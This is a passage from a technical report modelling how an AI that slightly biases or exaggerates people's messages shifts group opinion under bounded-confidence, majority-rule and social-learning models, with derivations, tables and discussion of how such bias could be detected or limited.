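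An earlier paper, *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014), models 50 ordinary people and between 1 and 50 radicals, who all hold the opinion 0.9, and counts how many ordinary people end up at the radicals' opinion. For some confidence bounds, the count fell slightly as the number of radicals rose. For others, it was zero with a few radicals, jumped to all 50 with somewhat more, and fell again with more still. Hegselmann cautions that he ran each combination of confidence bound and number of radicals only once, always from the same evenly spaced starting opinions.

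Giving an AI more weight can reduce its following, because it may pull its nearest listeners out of range of people they would otherwise have brought along. Suppose the six people from the table have a wider bound of 0.37, and we add an AI whose opinion is fixed at 0.80. If the AI counts as one person, person 4 moves from 0.54 to 0.58 in the first round. Person 3, at 0.36, is still within range of person 4 and moves up in turn, and eventually all six reach 0.80. If the AI counts as twenty people, person 4 moves to 0.75 in the first round, which is out of person 3's range. The top three then go to 0.80, and the bottom three settle at 0.27.

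Simulations of mass media show a similar pattern. Pineda and Buendía (2014), in *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, added a media source to both models and found that, for some parameter values, it persuaded fewer people when its intensity was too high. Gündüç (2021), in *The Effect of Social Media on Shaping Individuals Opinion Formation*, simulated an election campaign in a society split equally between two parties and found that a very small outside influence was enough to break the tie by converting some of the weakly committed.

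### Li and colleagues' three kinds of user

Li, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics*, a preprint that appeared in a journal in 2026, applied the Hegselmann–Krause model to language models. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the population contains three kinds of people:

- Non-users average the opinions of neighbours within their bound, giving more weight to neighbours with more connections.
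- Partial users do the same but also include the AI's opinion if it is within their bound. The AI gets the highest weight that any neighbour could have.
- Full users adopt the AI's opinion and ignore everyone else.

The model has seven parameters: the number of people, the number of rounds, the confidence bound, the shares of the three kinds of user, and the AI's opinion, which never changes. In initial tests, the number of people and the number of rounds made little difference to the average opinion, so Li and colleagues varied the other five. They simulated each of 7,986 combinations 100 times.

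In the simulations, the average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's opinion. The size and direction of this change were significantly correlated with the AI's opinion but not with the confidence bound or the shares of users. The shares of users still matter, since changing them had a substantial effect on the results in the initial tests. This effect doesn't appear in the correlation because the simulations covered positive and negative AI opinions equally. A larger share of users would produce larger upward shifts in half of the simulations and larger downward shifts in the other half, and these cancel out.

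In their model, opinion diversity, measured as the standard deviation of final opinions, was 38.6% higher when everyone was a partial user of the AI (0.370) than when nobody used it (0.267). Diversity was zero when everyone was a full user, which follows directly from the rule that full users copy the AI.

A larger standard deviation can also mean that two camps have moved further apart. If an AI with an opinion of 0.80 draws a camp at 0.62 up to its opinion and a camp at 0.28 ignores it, the standard deviation rises by about half, from 0.17 to 0.26, although there are still only two opinions. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the spread was smallest when the AI's opinion was close to the population's starting average. They describe greater diversity as a benefit of partial reliance, but whether it is a benefit depends on why the standard deviation rose.

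All of this evidence comes from simulations. The people are points in a randomly generated network with random starting opinions, and the language model is a single number that the researchers chose. The results follow from the update rules and do not measure how far a real person's opinion moves after they consult an AI.

### An AI inside the messages

In Li and colleagues' model, the AI is an extra source that people can ignore if its opinion is too far from their own. The main model of Tsirtsis and colleagues has an AI intermediary but no confidence bound. The following derivation, which is new to this report, combines an AI intermediary with a confidence bound.

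Consider a camp of n people who all hold the opinion c. The AI adds b to every message they send one another but does not alter anyone's perception of their own opinion. Each person therefore perceives one opinion at c and n−1 opinions at c + b. People compare what they perceive with their own opinion, so there are two cases:

- If b is no greater than ε, everyone includes all the messages in their average. The camp's new opinion is c + b(n−1)/n.
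- If b is greater than ε, everyone ignores all the messages, and the camp stays at c.

In the first case, everyone has moved by the same amount, so they still agree and the next round shifts them all again. The camp drifts by nearly the full tilt, b, each round. With 100 people and a tilt of 0.007, its opinion rises by 0.0069 a round, or about 0.07 in ten rounds. In the pairwise model, each meeting raises both people's opinions by μb, which is half the tilt if they meet in the middle.

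The confidence bound limits how far a message can be from its reader's current opinion and still influence them, but not how far the reader can move over many rounds. With a bound of 0.2, an AI that openly states an opinion of 0.80 can't influence someone at 0.28, but an AI that edits messages from that person's friends can, as long as it keeps each edit below 0.2. The friends have also moved by the next round, so readers never notice a growing gap between their own opinions and the messages they receive. The drift is fastest when the edits are just below the bound and stops when they exceed it, so an AI that makes larger edits could have less influence than one that makes smaller edits.

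People who hear nobody (n = 1) do not drift, because the AI has no message to alter. With a bound of 0.3, Cal, at 0.75, is too far from Ben to hear him. Ann and Ben agree on about 0.30 after one round and then drift upwards together under the standard AI. Cal stays at 0.75 for about 34 rounds, until Ben's edited messages come within 0.3 of him. He then averages his own opinion with Ben's and drops to 0.60, so the AI's first effect is to lower his opinion even though it favours higher ones.

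### Two camps under the linear rule

A real AI may not add the same amount to every message. The linear rule moves each message 2% of the way to a neutral point of 0.80, so messages farther from that point move more. Suppose there are 100 people at 0.28 and 100 at 0.62, close to where the six people in the table ended up, and the bound is again 0.2. Without an AI, the two camps would stay there forever, with an average of 0.45.

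The table compares an AI that acts inside people's messages with one that openly states an opinion of 0.80. To make the comparison fair, anyone who listens to the second AI gives its opinion a weight of 2%.

| Rounds | Average opinion with an open AI | Average opinion with an AI inside messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.466 | 0.513 |
| 25 | 0.486 | 0.588 |
| 27 | 0.488 | 0.547 |
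| 100 | 0.528 | 0.742 |
| Long run | 0.540 | 0.800 |

The open AI moves only the upper camp, which is 0.18 away from it. The lower camp ignores it, so the average cannot rise above 0.54. The AI inside the messages moves both camps and eventually brings everyone to 0.80. Its amplification factor is 50, the same as in the DeGroot model, where nobody ignores anyone.

The dip after round 25 happens when the camps merge. The lower camp has further to rise and moves faster, so the gap between the camps narrows. Because the AI raises the lower camp's messages, they come within the upper camp's bound before the upper camp's messages come within the lower camp's. For one round, the upper camp listens to the lower camp but the lower camp does not listen to it, so the upper camp drops sharply. The average takes about nine rounds to recover. If the AI instead added 0.007 to every message, both camps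 would rise at the same speed and could not merge until the upper one reached the top of the scale.

A tilt generally causes this one-sided listening. If the AI raises messages by b, people accept messages from others whose true opinions are up to ε + b below their own, but only up to ε − b above. Hegselmann and Krause modelled people who listen further in one direction than the other and found that the average opinion moves in that direction. Here people listen further downward, which pulls the average down, against the AI's upward tilt.

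In a large population with opinions spread evenly across the scale, the two effects cancel for everyone who isn't near an end, so the AI changes little for them at first. The true opinions that such a person accepts average b below their own, and the AI adds b back. The drift begins once people have gathered into camps narrow enough for all their members to hear one another, which took only five rounds in the example with six people.

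### Noise

Because of the same cancellation, random errors in messages slow the drift, though they don't reverse it. If errors, such as those from careless wording, add to the AI's tilt, messages with upward errors are slightly more likely to exceed the bound than messages with downward errors, so people discard more of them. In a large camp with a bound of 0.2, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would reduce the drift to about 77% of the tilt. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, as large as the bound, would reduce it to 29%.

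*Noisy bounded confidence models for opinion dynamics* (2020) adds small random changes to each person's opinion and includes groups with fixed opinions, which can represent advertising. The random changes could help a source that openly holds a distant opinion, because some of the people who ignore it would occasionally move close enough to its opinion to listen. An AI that acts through the messages people send each other depends less on such changes.

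### Unequal confidence bounds

Real people presumably differ in how much disagreement they tolerate. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 192 people with a bound of 0.2 and 8 with a bound of 0.4. Two camps formed at first, with opinions near 0.35 and 0.75. The eight open-minded people kept talking to both camps, which slowly moved together and merged after about 60 meetings per person. Lorenz reports that a population with two different bounds can reach consensus even if both are well below the level a uniform population would need. This consensus can be far from the starting average, since open-minded people tend to drift towards closed-minded ones.

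A few open-minded people could therefore carry an open AI's influence into a camp that ignores it. Pansanella (2024), in *Biased Echoes*, likewise finds that extremist media shift the consensus in open-minded populations. But open-minded people do not always connect the camps. Lorenz describes them in the Hegselmann–Krause model as "sitting between the chairs", because they listen to closed-minded camps on both sides but neither camp listens to them. Differences in open-mindedness can thus help or hinder an open AI's influence. Pineda and Buendía found that their media source persuaded most people when these differences were moderate.

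The effect of an AI that edits messages depends on whether a person's bound is larger than the edit. In the two-camp example, the largest edit at the start is 0.0104, to messages in the lower camp. Only people who ignored anyone more than about one point away from them on a 100-point scale would reject it. They would stay at 0.28 and hold the others back somewhat, because the others would still listen to them.

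### Adding stubbornness

Li and colleagues include a parameter they call stubbornness, which is the weight people give their current opinion rather than their starting one. It slows changes in opinion but doesn't pull people back toward their starting opinion, so it cannot stop a sustained drift.

Stubbornness in the Friedkin–Johnsen sense stops the drift. A camp whose members all listen to one another is an averaging network, so the limit given earlier, (1−λ)/λ times a constant tilt, applies to any large camp.

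Under the linear rule with λ = 0.1, two camps whose members' starting opinions were 0.28 and 0.62 settle at about 0.36 and 0.65, still too far apart to influence each other. The average is 0.503, the same as for an equally stubborn population with no confidence bound. An open AI with 2% of its listeners' attention would raise the average only to 0.464, because it still cannot reach the lower camp. With λ = 0.01, the AI inside the messages would bring the camps close enough to merge, and the average would settle near 0.68, almost the same as without a bound. Stubbornness therefore limits the intermediary far more than the confidence bound does, while both limit an open AI.

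## Majority rules, yes-or-no opinions and listeners who correct for bias

When people average what they hear and have no attachment to their starting opinions, even the slightest AI bias eventually moves everyone to the neutral point. This prediction assumes that people respond to every small change in a message and take each message at face value. It fails if people hold only yes-or-no opinions and follow the majority, because a weak bias then changes little except the outcome of near-ties. It also fails if people know how the AI alters messages and correct for it, although a slightly wrong correction can leave a bias that still accumulates.

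### Copying one neighbour

In the voter model, everyone answers yes or no, and in each round each person copies the answer of one randomly chosen neighbour. *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models* (Cruciani, Quattropani and colleagues, 2020) adds a biased channel, in which people always hear a "yes" correctly but hear a "no" as a "yes" with probability p. If a share x of a well-mixed population says "no", the expected share in the next round is (1−p)x.

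"No" therefore loses the same fraction of its supporters every round. With p = 0.02, a 55% majority for "no" disappears after five rounds and a unanimous one after 35. Cruciani and colleagues prove that "yes" takes the majority for any p above zero, within a number of rounds that depends on p but not on the size of the population. The proof assumes a large population where everyone updates at once and has many neighbours (the smallest number of neighbours must grow faster than the logarithm of the population size). On average, this is the DeGroot model again, with the neutral point at 1.

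### Following the majority of three

Now suppose that each person samples three neighbours at random and adopts the majority answer. A sampled person comes across as a "no" with probability u = (1−p)x. The chance that at least two of the three do so is 3u² − 2u³, so the share of "no" stays constant only if

x = 3(1−p)²x² − 2(1−p)³x³

One solution is x = 0, where everybody says "yes". Dividing by x gives a quadratic equation for the others:

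2(1−p)³x² − 3(1−p)²x + 1 = 0

This has real solutions only if 9(1−p)⁴ − 8(1−p)³ is at least zero. The expression factorises into (1−p)³(1−9p), so the condition is p ≤ 1/9. Above that threshold, "yes" wins from any start. Below it, the larger solution is the level at which an established "no" majority settles, and the smaller one is a tipping point. The formula gives these values:

| Chance of hearing "no" as "yes" (p) | "Yes" wins if it starts above | Otherwise "yes" settles near |
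|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48.5% | 0.03% |
| 0.02 | 46.8% | 0.13% |
| 0.05 | 41.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.10 | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Above 1/9 | 0% | – |

With p = 0.02, a "yes" side that starts at 45% falls to 35% after five rounds and 3% after ten, but one that starts at 48% rises to 55% and then 91%. This happens because majority sampling enlarges any existing lead. Near an even split, each round multiplies the leading side's distance from 50% by about 1.5, after the AI has taken about p/2 off the "no" side. "No" keeps growing only if it starts more than about 1.5p above half, so a 2% bias can overturn a "no" majority of up to about 53%.

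As the bias grows, an established majority collapses suddenly. The two solutions meet at 27/32 when p = 1/9, so support for "no" is still about 84% just below this threshold and falls to zero just above it.

Cruciani and colleagues prove the threshold under the same conditions as their voter result, with each person's starting answer drawn independently. "Survives" here means that, below the threshold, reaching unanimous "yes" takes longer than any fixed power of the population size. A finite population always gets there eventually, because unanimous "yes" is the only state it can never leave.

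They also show that the threshold is the same if the AI acts on people instead of messages, switching each person to "yes" with probability p after they sample their neighbours. Sample size matters more. With random tie-breaking, asking two neighbours is equivalent to asking one, so it gives no protection, and asking four is equivalent to asking three. As samples grow, the threshold rises from 1/9 towards 1/2. The tipping point for "yes" at p = 0.02 also moves closer to half, to about 49%.

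### The standard example with yes-or-no opinions

Reversing one "no" in fifty is a cruder intervention than moving every message 2% of the way to 0.80. The second intervention turns a "no" into a "yes" only if the sender's opinion is just below the cut-off of 0.5. That is about 1.2% of "no" messages if opinions are evenly spread across the scale, and none if nobody is near the cut-off.

An AI can match the standard example in the aggregate by turning 1.6% of "no" messages into "yes" and 0.4% of "yes" messages into "no". The share of "yes" messages that people hear is then 0.98 times the true share plus 0.016, which is the linear rule with a neutral point of 0.80. This lowers the tipping point for a majority of three to 48.1%.

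| Rule | "Yes" at the start | Long run without the AI | Long run with the AI | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one neighbour | 45% | 45% on average | 80% | 50 |
| Majority of three | 45% | 0% | 0.08% | 0.12 |
| Majority of three | 49% | 0% | Nearly 100% | About 160 |

A single amplification factor cannot describe a population that follows majorities, because the same AI has almost no effect on one population and reverses the outcome in another that differs from the first by four points.

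Even when a country has a clear majority, some groups within it can also be close to switching. Cruciani and colleagues point out that contacts outside a group act on it like a biased channel. Suppose a group that says "no" has 10% of its contacts in a group that always says "yes". Without an AI, this is equivalent to p = 0.10, and about 93% of the group still says "no". If an AI also turns 2% of the group's own "no" messages into "yes", the combined bias is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98, or 11.8%. This is just above the 1/9 threshold, so the "no" majority collapses. A weak AI bias could therefore decide the outcome in a group that was already close to switching, even if nobody in it was undecided at the start.

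### Platforms that show one side more often

A platform that selects posts can create a tipping point even if people copy only one neighbour at a time. *Opinion formation on social networks with algorithmic bias* (Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez, 2021) models a platform that hides some posts from people who disagree with them. People copy a neighbour they can still see, and occasionally change their answer independently. If the platform hides both sides' posts equally often, a well-mixed population goes to whichever side starts ahead. If it hides one side's posts slightly more often, the tipping point moves away from 50%, and a strong imbalance makes consensus on that side impossible.

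If people never change their answers independently, the equations of Peralta and colleagues give a simple formula for the tipping point. Let A be the chance that the platform hides a "yes" post from someone who says "no", and B the chance that it hides a "no" post from someone who says "yes". In a large and well-connected population, "yes" wins if it starts above

A(1−B) / [A(1−B) + B(1−A)]

With A = 0.79 and B = 0.81, the tipping point is 46.9%, almost the same as for a majority of three with p = 0.02. If the platform hides some "no" posts but never a "yes" post, the tipping point is zero and "yes" always wins, as in the biased voter model. Hiding "yes" posts too protects "no" in this model, because people who say "no" then mostly see one another's posts.

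The imbalance needed depends on the outcome. Peralta and colleagues simulated 20,000 people in two equal groups with few links between them, a platform that hid an average of 80% of disagreeing posts, and a 1% rate of independent opinion changes. A difference of about two percentage points between the hiding rates was enough to end an otherwise lasting split between the groups. According to their equations, ruling out consensus on the disfavoured side takes a difference of about 29 points.

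Favouring one answer doesn't always reduce polarisation. If the platform favours the smaller group's opinion, the split can become more durable, because the larger group finds it harder to win the smaller one over. When the imbalance is only just strong enough to rule out an outcome, the population can stay near that outcome for a long time before it moves. Peralta and colleagues note that this delay could matter for elections, where only opinions on the day count.

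### The weighted median

The weighted median is the closest equivalent of a majority on a continuous scale. Wenjun Mei and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to averaging in *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (2019). People order the opinions they hear and adopt the one at which the running total of weights reaches half. A median depends only on the order of opinions, whereas under averaging an opinion pulls harder the further it is from the person's own. Critics of averaging find this stronger pull unrealistic, according to *Modeling, Analysis, and Control of Continuous-Time Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (2024).

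*Convergence, Consensus and Dissensus in the Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (2022) proves that opinions under this rule almost surely settle in finite time. *Long-Time and Short-Time Dynamics in a Weighted-Median Opinion Model on Networks* (2024) points out a drawback, which is that people never compromise because they can only adopt an opinion that somebody already holds.

If a group already agrees on 0.45 and an AI intermediary handles every message, everyone hears 0.457 from everyone else. People who give less than half of their weight to their own opinion adopt 0.457, and the group continues this way to 0.80, as fast as in the DeGroot averaging model. But if the AI handles less than half of the influence on each person, the median stays at 0.45 and the AI has no effect. In the averaging model, a single affected link was enough to move everyone.

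The median rule therefore protects a group that already agrees from an AI that handles messages carrying less than half of the influence on each person, however much it alters them. A majority of three gives less protection, because an AI that reverses slightly more than one "no" in nine can overturn even a unanimous "no". The median rule doesn't protect people from an AI that slightly alters nearly all messages, but most slight changes disappear when people communicate only a yes or a no.

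### Listeners who know the bias

So far, people have taken messages at face value. A listener who knows the transformation f can reverse it. Under the linear rule,

sender's opinion = [perceived opinion − (1−m)ν] / m

If everyone does this for every message, opinions evolve exactly as they would without the AI, whichever updating rule people follow. When the AI reverses whole answers at random, nobody can tell which ones, but a reader who sees many answers can still correct the total. With p = 0.02, a reader who counts 46.1% "yes" can work out that the true share is 45%. Correction is impossible only if the AI gives different opinions the same wording, because then f has no inverse.

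A correction that is slightly wrong can reduce the initial bias but make the eventual outcome worse. Suppose everyone knows that m = 0.98 but believes that the neutral point is 0.70 instead of 0.80. Each corrected opinion is then too high by 0.002, whatever the sender's opinion was. This is less than a third of the original bias of 0.007, and with stubbornness of λ = 0.1 the long-run shift falls from 0.053 to 0.018. Without stubbornness, though, the correction replaces a pull towards 0.80 with a constant offset, which would carry the average from 0.45 to the top of the scale in about 270 rounds. If people believed that the neutral point was 0.90, they would overcorrect and drift to the bottom instead.

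Overestimating m is less harmful. People who know the neutral point but believe m = 0.99 leave about half of the pull in place, so they still move towards 0.80, but more slowly.

### Small misperceptions among rational people

People in the examples above apply a fixed correction and then average. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) shows that even fully rational people, who keep revising their beliefs in light of everything they see, may not notice that something is wrong.

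In their model, a very large population tries to learn a fact, such as the quality of a new product, that can take any value in a range. Each person gets one private clue at the start. In every later period, each person meets someone at random and sees which of two actions that person takes, for example whether they recommend the product. Actions depend on tastes as well as beliefs, so people need to know how tastes vary to learn from what others do. If they know this exactly, almost everyone eventually learns the truth.

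The paper's main theorem concerns people who are slightly wrong about the distribution of tastes. For any value in the range, an arbitrarily small error can leave almost everyone certain of that value, whatever the truth is. The theorem assumes that everyone makes the same error and takes for granted that everyone else sees the distribution the same way. It doesn't show that every small error has this effect. For errors in general, a second theorem shows that long-run beliefs change only in coarse steps as the truth varies, provided that the true and perceived distributions are both analytic, a strong form of smoothness.

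This happens because the private clues count for less as people observe more actions, and other people's actions depend on the truth only through their beliefs. Beliefs stop changing once the actions people see match the ones they expect, which can happen at a value unrelated to the truth.

The theorems concern differences in taste, so they apply only by analogy to an AI that alters messages. In the closest case that Frick and colleagues discuss, a product has fake recommenders, and people who underestimate the number of fakes become drastically overoptimistic. Similarly, suppose that an AI turns 2% of "no" messages into "yes" and readers allow for only 1.5%. Whatever they currently believe, they see slightly more "yes" messages than they expect. They become more favourable and more of them say "yes", but they still see more "yes" messages than they expect, so their opinions keep rising until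 they reach the top of the range.

Two conditions make the result less alarming. First, if the fact can take only a limited number of values, people still learn the truth when the error is below some threshold, which shrinks as the number of values grows. Second, if people keep receiving fresh evidence that depends directly on the truth, misreading it slightly leaves them only slightly wrong.

*Learning about informativeness* (2024) contrasts the theorem with work by Bohren and Hauser, who found that social learning survives minor errors. Frick and colleagues trace the difference to an assumption in such models that keeps people's learning connected to the truth. Fresh evidence has a similar effect to stubbornness in the averaging models, because both keep bringing people back to something the AI has not altered. People should therefore be safer when they can check a claim against their own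 experience than when they learn about it almost entirely from other people's posts.

### Messages that pass through many hands

Correcting for bias is harder when an AI can alter the same message several times. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2018) studies a listener at the end of many independent chains of people, each chain passing on a yes-or-no message. At every step, "no" changes to "yes" at one rate and "yes" changes to "no" at another.

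At the rates used above, 1.6% and 0.4%, a message that started as a "no" is more likely than not to arrive as a "yes" after 49 steps. As the chains get longer, the share of "yes" messages approaches 80% whether the truth is "yes" or "no". After 200 steps, 80.4% of the messages reaching the listener would be "yes" if the truth were "yes", and 78.6% if it were "no".

A listener who knows both rates exactly can still learn from this small difference given enough chains, and the number required grows exponentially with their length. But Jackson and colleagues prove that a listener who is unsure of the ratio between the rates learns nothing in the limit of long chains, however many chains there are. In the example, a listener who thinks the AI alone could produce any share from 78% to 82% cannot tell whether 80.4% reflects the truth or the AI.

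The theorem assumes that all the chains have the same length, which grows without limit, and that people are equally likely to pass on either answer. It also assumes that the listener considers a continuous range of ratios possible and gives no single ratio a positive probability.

Long chains do occur. Jackson and colleagues cite a study of online memes in which messages had typically travelled dozens of steps, and some had travelled hundreds. But an AI would have this effect only if it reworked the message at each step, because the bias enters just once if people forward an edited post unchanged.

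Most people also hear from some sources close to them, which makes partial learning possible. In *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth*, Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022) therefore recommend limiting how many times people can forward a message or, failing that, how many people they can send it to. Either limit raises the share of messages that have travelled only a short distance, and a platform can impose it without reading the messages.

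### Whether ordinary readers could learn the correction

Readers cannot work out from edited messages alone how much to correct for the AI's bias. Messages averaging 0.457 could come from a public averaging 0.45 with a biased AI, or from a public averaging 0.457 with no AI. To tell these cases apart, readers need something to compare the messages with.

The best way to detect an AI's bias is to compare messages with their originals. If the AI's edits varied randomly around their average with a standard deviation of 0.05, it would take about 200 pairs to detect a bias of 0.007 with reasonable confidence. Writers who use an AI tool have such pairs, as do people who read both a post and an AI's explanation of it. People who see only the improved version of a post would have to compare edited messages with unedited ones from similar people. If opinions had a standard deviation of 0.2, this would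 take about 6,500 messages of each kind, all reliably labeled. A platform or an outside auditor could do this far more easily than a reader.

Experiments also give little reason to expect people to use such information well. In *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices*, Foroughifar (2021) gave the same subjects equivalent information with and without social interaction. They made more errors when the information came from other people's choices, apparently because they were unsure how those people behaved. An AI with an unknown bias would add to this uncertainty. In their later article, Jackson and colleagues consider it unrealistic that people know the exact error rates, and assume that people follow the majority of the messages they receive.

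A mixed population is more plausible than one in which everybody corrects or nobody does. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2022) build their model and experiments around such a mixture in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, with some people who reason as Bayesians and others who follow their neighbours' previous guesses. In the standard example with λ = 0.1, if half of a well-mixed population corrected perfectly for the AI, the average would shift by 0.029 instead of 0.053. The people who corrected would still shift by 0.026, compared with 0.032 for everyone else. They can remove what the AI adds to a message, but the messages the sender read have already shifted the sender's opinion.

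## Intermediaries that differ, exaggerate or learn from users

In the models so far, one AI with a fixed neutral point handles everyone's messages. But people use different assistants, some of which may make opinions more extreme instead of moving them all in one direction, and developers may retrain AI models on opinions that earlier AI models helped to shape. Some of these complications reduce the shift in average opinion, while others mainly change how far apart people's opinions are.

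The propositions of Tsirtsis and colleagues cover only a single AI with m below 1, so the formulas below for several assistants and for exaggeration are new calculations.

### Several assistants

Suppose that assistant k has a neutral point νₖ and a pull pₖ, and handles a share φₖ of all messages. If people's choice of assistant has nothing to do with their opinions and everyone hears everyone equally, the assistants together act like a single AI with

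combined pull = sum of φₖpₖ

combined neutral point = (sum of φₖpₖνₖ) / (sum of φₖpₖ)

The combined neutral point is the average of the assistants' neutral points, weighted by how much each assistant is used and how strongly it pulls. The table pairs the standard AI (a neutral point of 0.80 and a pull of 2%) with a second assistant. Each handles half of the messages, the average opinion starts at 0.45, and everyone has stubbornness λ = 0.1.

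| Second assistant | Combined neutral point | Long-run shift in average |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 0.80 | +0.053 |
| Neutral point 0.70, pull 2% | 0.75 | +0.046 |
| Neutral point 0.20, pull 2% | 0.50 | +0.008 |
| Neutral point 0.10, pull 2% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Neutral point 0.10, pull 4% | 0.33 | −0.025 |

Opposed biases cancel only when the combined neutral point equals the public's average. Assistants at 0.80 and 0.20 are balanced around the middle of the scale, but they still raise this public's average because it starts slightly below the middle. A pair whose biases cancel for a public averaging 0.45 would raise the average of a public at 0.30. In the DeGroot model, where nobody is stubborn, everyone would end at the combined neutral point wherever they started.

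If every assistant has a neutral point above the public's average, their combined neutral point is above it too. Competition can then change the size of the shift but not remove it. This may be the more realistic case, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families have largely similar biases. An assistant with a neutral point of 0.30 and the usual 2% pull would have to handle 70% of messages to cancel the standard AI's effect.

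Even when the effects of different assistants cancel out in the average, they can push groups apart. Suppose that two groups both start at 0.45, and one uses an assistant at 0.80 while the other uses one at 0.10. If the groups never talk to each other, they settle at 0.503 and 0.397. The overall average is still 0.45, but the groups are now 0.107 apart. If everyone gives a tenth of their attention to the other group, the gap falls to 0.034, and if they divide their attention evenly between the groups, it disappears.

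If the assistants work on the receiver's side, for example by explaining posts, a gap of 0.013 remains even with mixing. This is because each group's assistant alters everything its members read, including posts from the other group.

Out and colleagues prove a related result for two opposed media outlets with equal reach, in a network where everyone has the same number of friends. Over the repeated periods of discussion described earlier, the average opinion never changes, but people's original opinions gradually lose their influence. Each person's final opinion depends only on the outlets' positions, the weight people give them and the pattern of friendships. If everyone gives their outlet the same weight as one friend and has exactly one friend who follows the other outlet, the two audiences end up a third as far apart as the outlets.

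In simulations of this model, an outlet that reached just one more person than its rival could eventually carry opinions to its extreme, because the outlets keep repositioning themselves around the current average. Assistants with fixed neutral points would not move this way, so a slight imbalance between them would shift the combined neutral point only slightly.

An assistant might also adapt to which side its user is on. *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (2022) models a platform that recommends content from a left-leaning or a right-leaning outlet, depending on the person's current opinion. If friends move someone's opinion across the middle, the platform switches to the other outlet. In this model, friends bring people's opinions together, while the recommendations push those opinions towards the two outlets.

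### Exaggeration

An AI that exaggerates has a similar effect without any outlets. The simplest rule is

f(x) = 0.5 + s(x − 0.5)

where s is above 1 and the result cannot go beyond 0 or 1. This is the earlier linear rule with a neutral point of 0.5 and m greater than 1. The AI still leaves an opinion of exactly 0.5 unchanged, but now it pushes every other opinion away from that point.

If opinions are balanced around 0.5 and everyone hears everyone equally, the AI's exaggeration doesn't change where people's opinions end up. The AI raises the messages from one side and lowers those from the other by the same amount, so the average message is still 0.5, and people respond only to that average.

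Like-minded groups are different because all their messages move the same way. Let D be a group's long-run distance from the middle and D₀ its starting distance. If its members all start with the same opinion and hear only one another, then

D = λD₀ + (1−λ)sD, which gives D = λD₀ / [1 − s(1−λ)]

With λ = 0.3 and s = 1.1, the distance is multiplied by 0.3/0.23, an increase of about 30%. A group at 0.60 moves to 0.630, and one at 0.40 moves to 0.370.

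Contact between groups limits this effect. In the next table, two groups of equal size start at 0.40 and 0.60, again with λ = 0.3 and s = 1.1. The overall average stays at 0.50.

| Attention given to own group | Long-run gap without the AI | Long-run gap with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 75% | 0.092 | 0.098 |
| 90% | 0.136 | 0.156 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.261 |

Only completely separate groups end up further apart than they started. In the 90% case, the gap is about 15% wider with the AI than without it, but conversation still brings the groups closer together. Researchers who only tracked the gap over time in a survey would see it shrink and could miss the AI's effect.

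The formula for D breaks down when s(1−λ) reaches 1, because each round then adds more exaggeration than stubbornness removes. This happens at s = 1.43 for λ = 0.3 and at s = 1.11 for λ = 0.1. Above this threshold, opinions move outwards until the end of the scale stops them. A group at 0.60 with λ = 0.3 and s = 1.5 would move outwards until all its messages read as 1. Its members would settle at 0.88, because they still give 30% of their weight to their starting opinion. In a well-mixed population above the threshold, even a tiny imbalance around 0.5 would keep growing in the same way.

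Exaggeration can have a larger amplification factor than a directional bias. Its factor is (1−λ)/[1 − s(1−λ)], which is 3.0 for stubbornness λ = 0.3 and s = 1.1, while the factor for a directional pull cannot exceed 2.3 at the same stubbornness. Exaggeration gets stronger as people move away from the middle, whereas a directional pull weakens as they approach the neutral point. For the standard public at 0.45, exaggeration adds a one-off bias of −0.005, and the average falls to about 0.435.

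An AI could easily both exaggerate opinions and tilt them in one direction, since Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem more extreme, and a model can be biased towards one side. Suppose an AI exaggerates with s = 1.1 and adds 0.007 to every message. It then leaves an opinion of 0.43 unchanged. It would raise the average opinion of a well-mixed public at 0.45 but lower that of one at 0.40, despite its upward tilt.

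### Exaggeration with a confidence bound

Lim and Bentley (2022), in *Opinion amplification causes extreme polarization in social networks*, simulated people who exaggerate their own opinions. They use "amplification" to mean this exaggeration, not the growth of a bias through a network. Each of 100 people started with a random opinion between −1 and 1 and had five links on average. Some people sometimes overstated their opinion by a random amount, away from zero. People listened only to expressed opinions within a set distance of their own, called a confidence bound.

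With a wide bound of 0.8, the whole population drifted to one extreme, positive in some runs and negative in others. This fits the calculation for a like-minded group. Tolerant people soon agree, their shared opinion inevitably falls slightly to one side of zero, and all exaggeration then pushes it further in that direction. With a narrow bound of 0.2, several camps formed and some became extreme. When half of the people exaggerated, there were extreme camps on both sides.

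With the narrow bound, weak exaggeration pushed opinions further apart than strong exaggeration did. Exaggerations of up to 0.2 roughly doubled the standard deviation of opinions over 400 rounds, while exaggerations of up to 0.5 or 0.8 left it near its starting level because listeners ignored the exaggerated messages.

The model has no stubbornness and no limits on its opinion scale, so opinions went well past the original range, which makes the extremes hard to interpret. One remedy Lim and Bentley tested was to expose everyone to five random opinions from the original range every second round, and this prevented the runaway drift. These outside opinions have much the same effect as stubbornness, since they keep bringing people back towards views that nobody has exaggerated.

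Human listeners can also produce this outward movement without an AI. In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012), people give extra weight to evidence for the side they already favour. If this bias is strong enough, someone exposed to a fixed mix of opinions moves to one extreme or the other, depending on which side of a threshold they started. *Dynamics of Opinions with Social Biases* (2018) proves that, in a related model, a group ends at 0 if all its members start below 0.5 and at 1 if they all start above it. A like-minded group becoming more extreme is therefore weak evidence that an AI exaggerated its members' messages.

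### A platform that learns from opinions it has shaped

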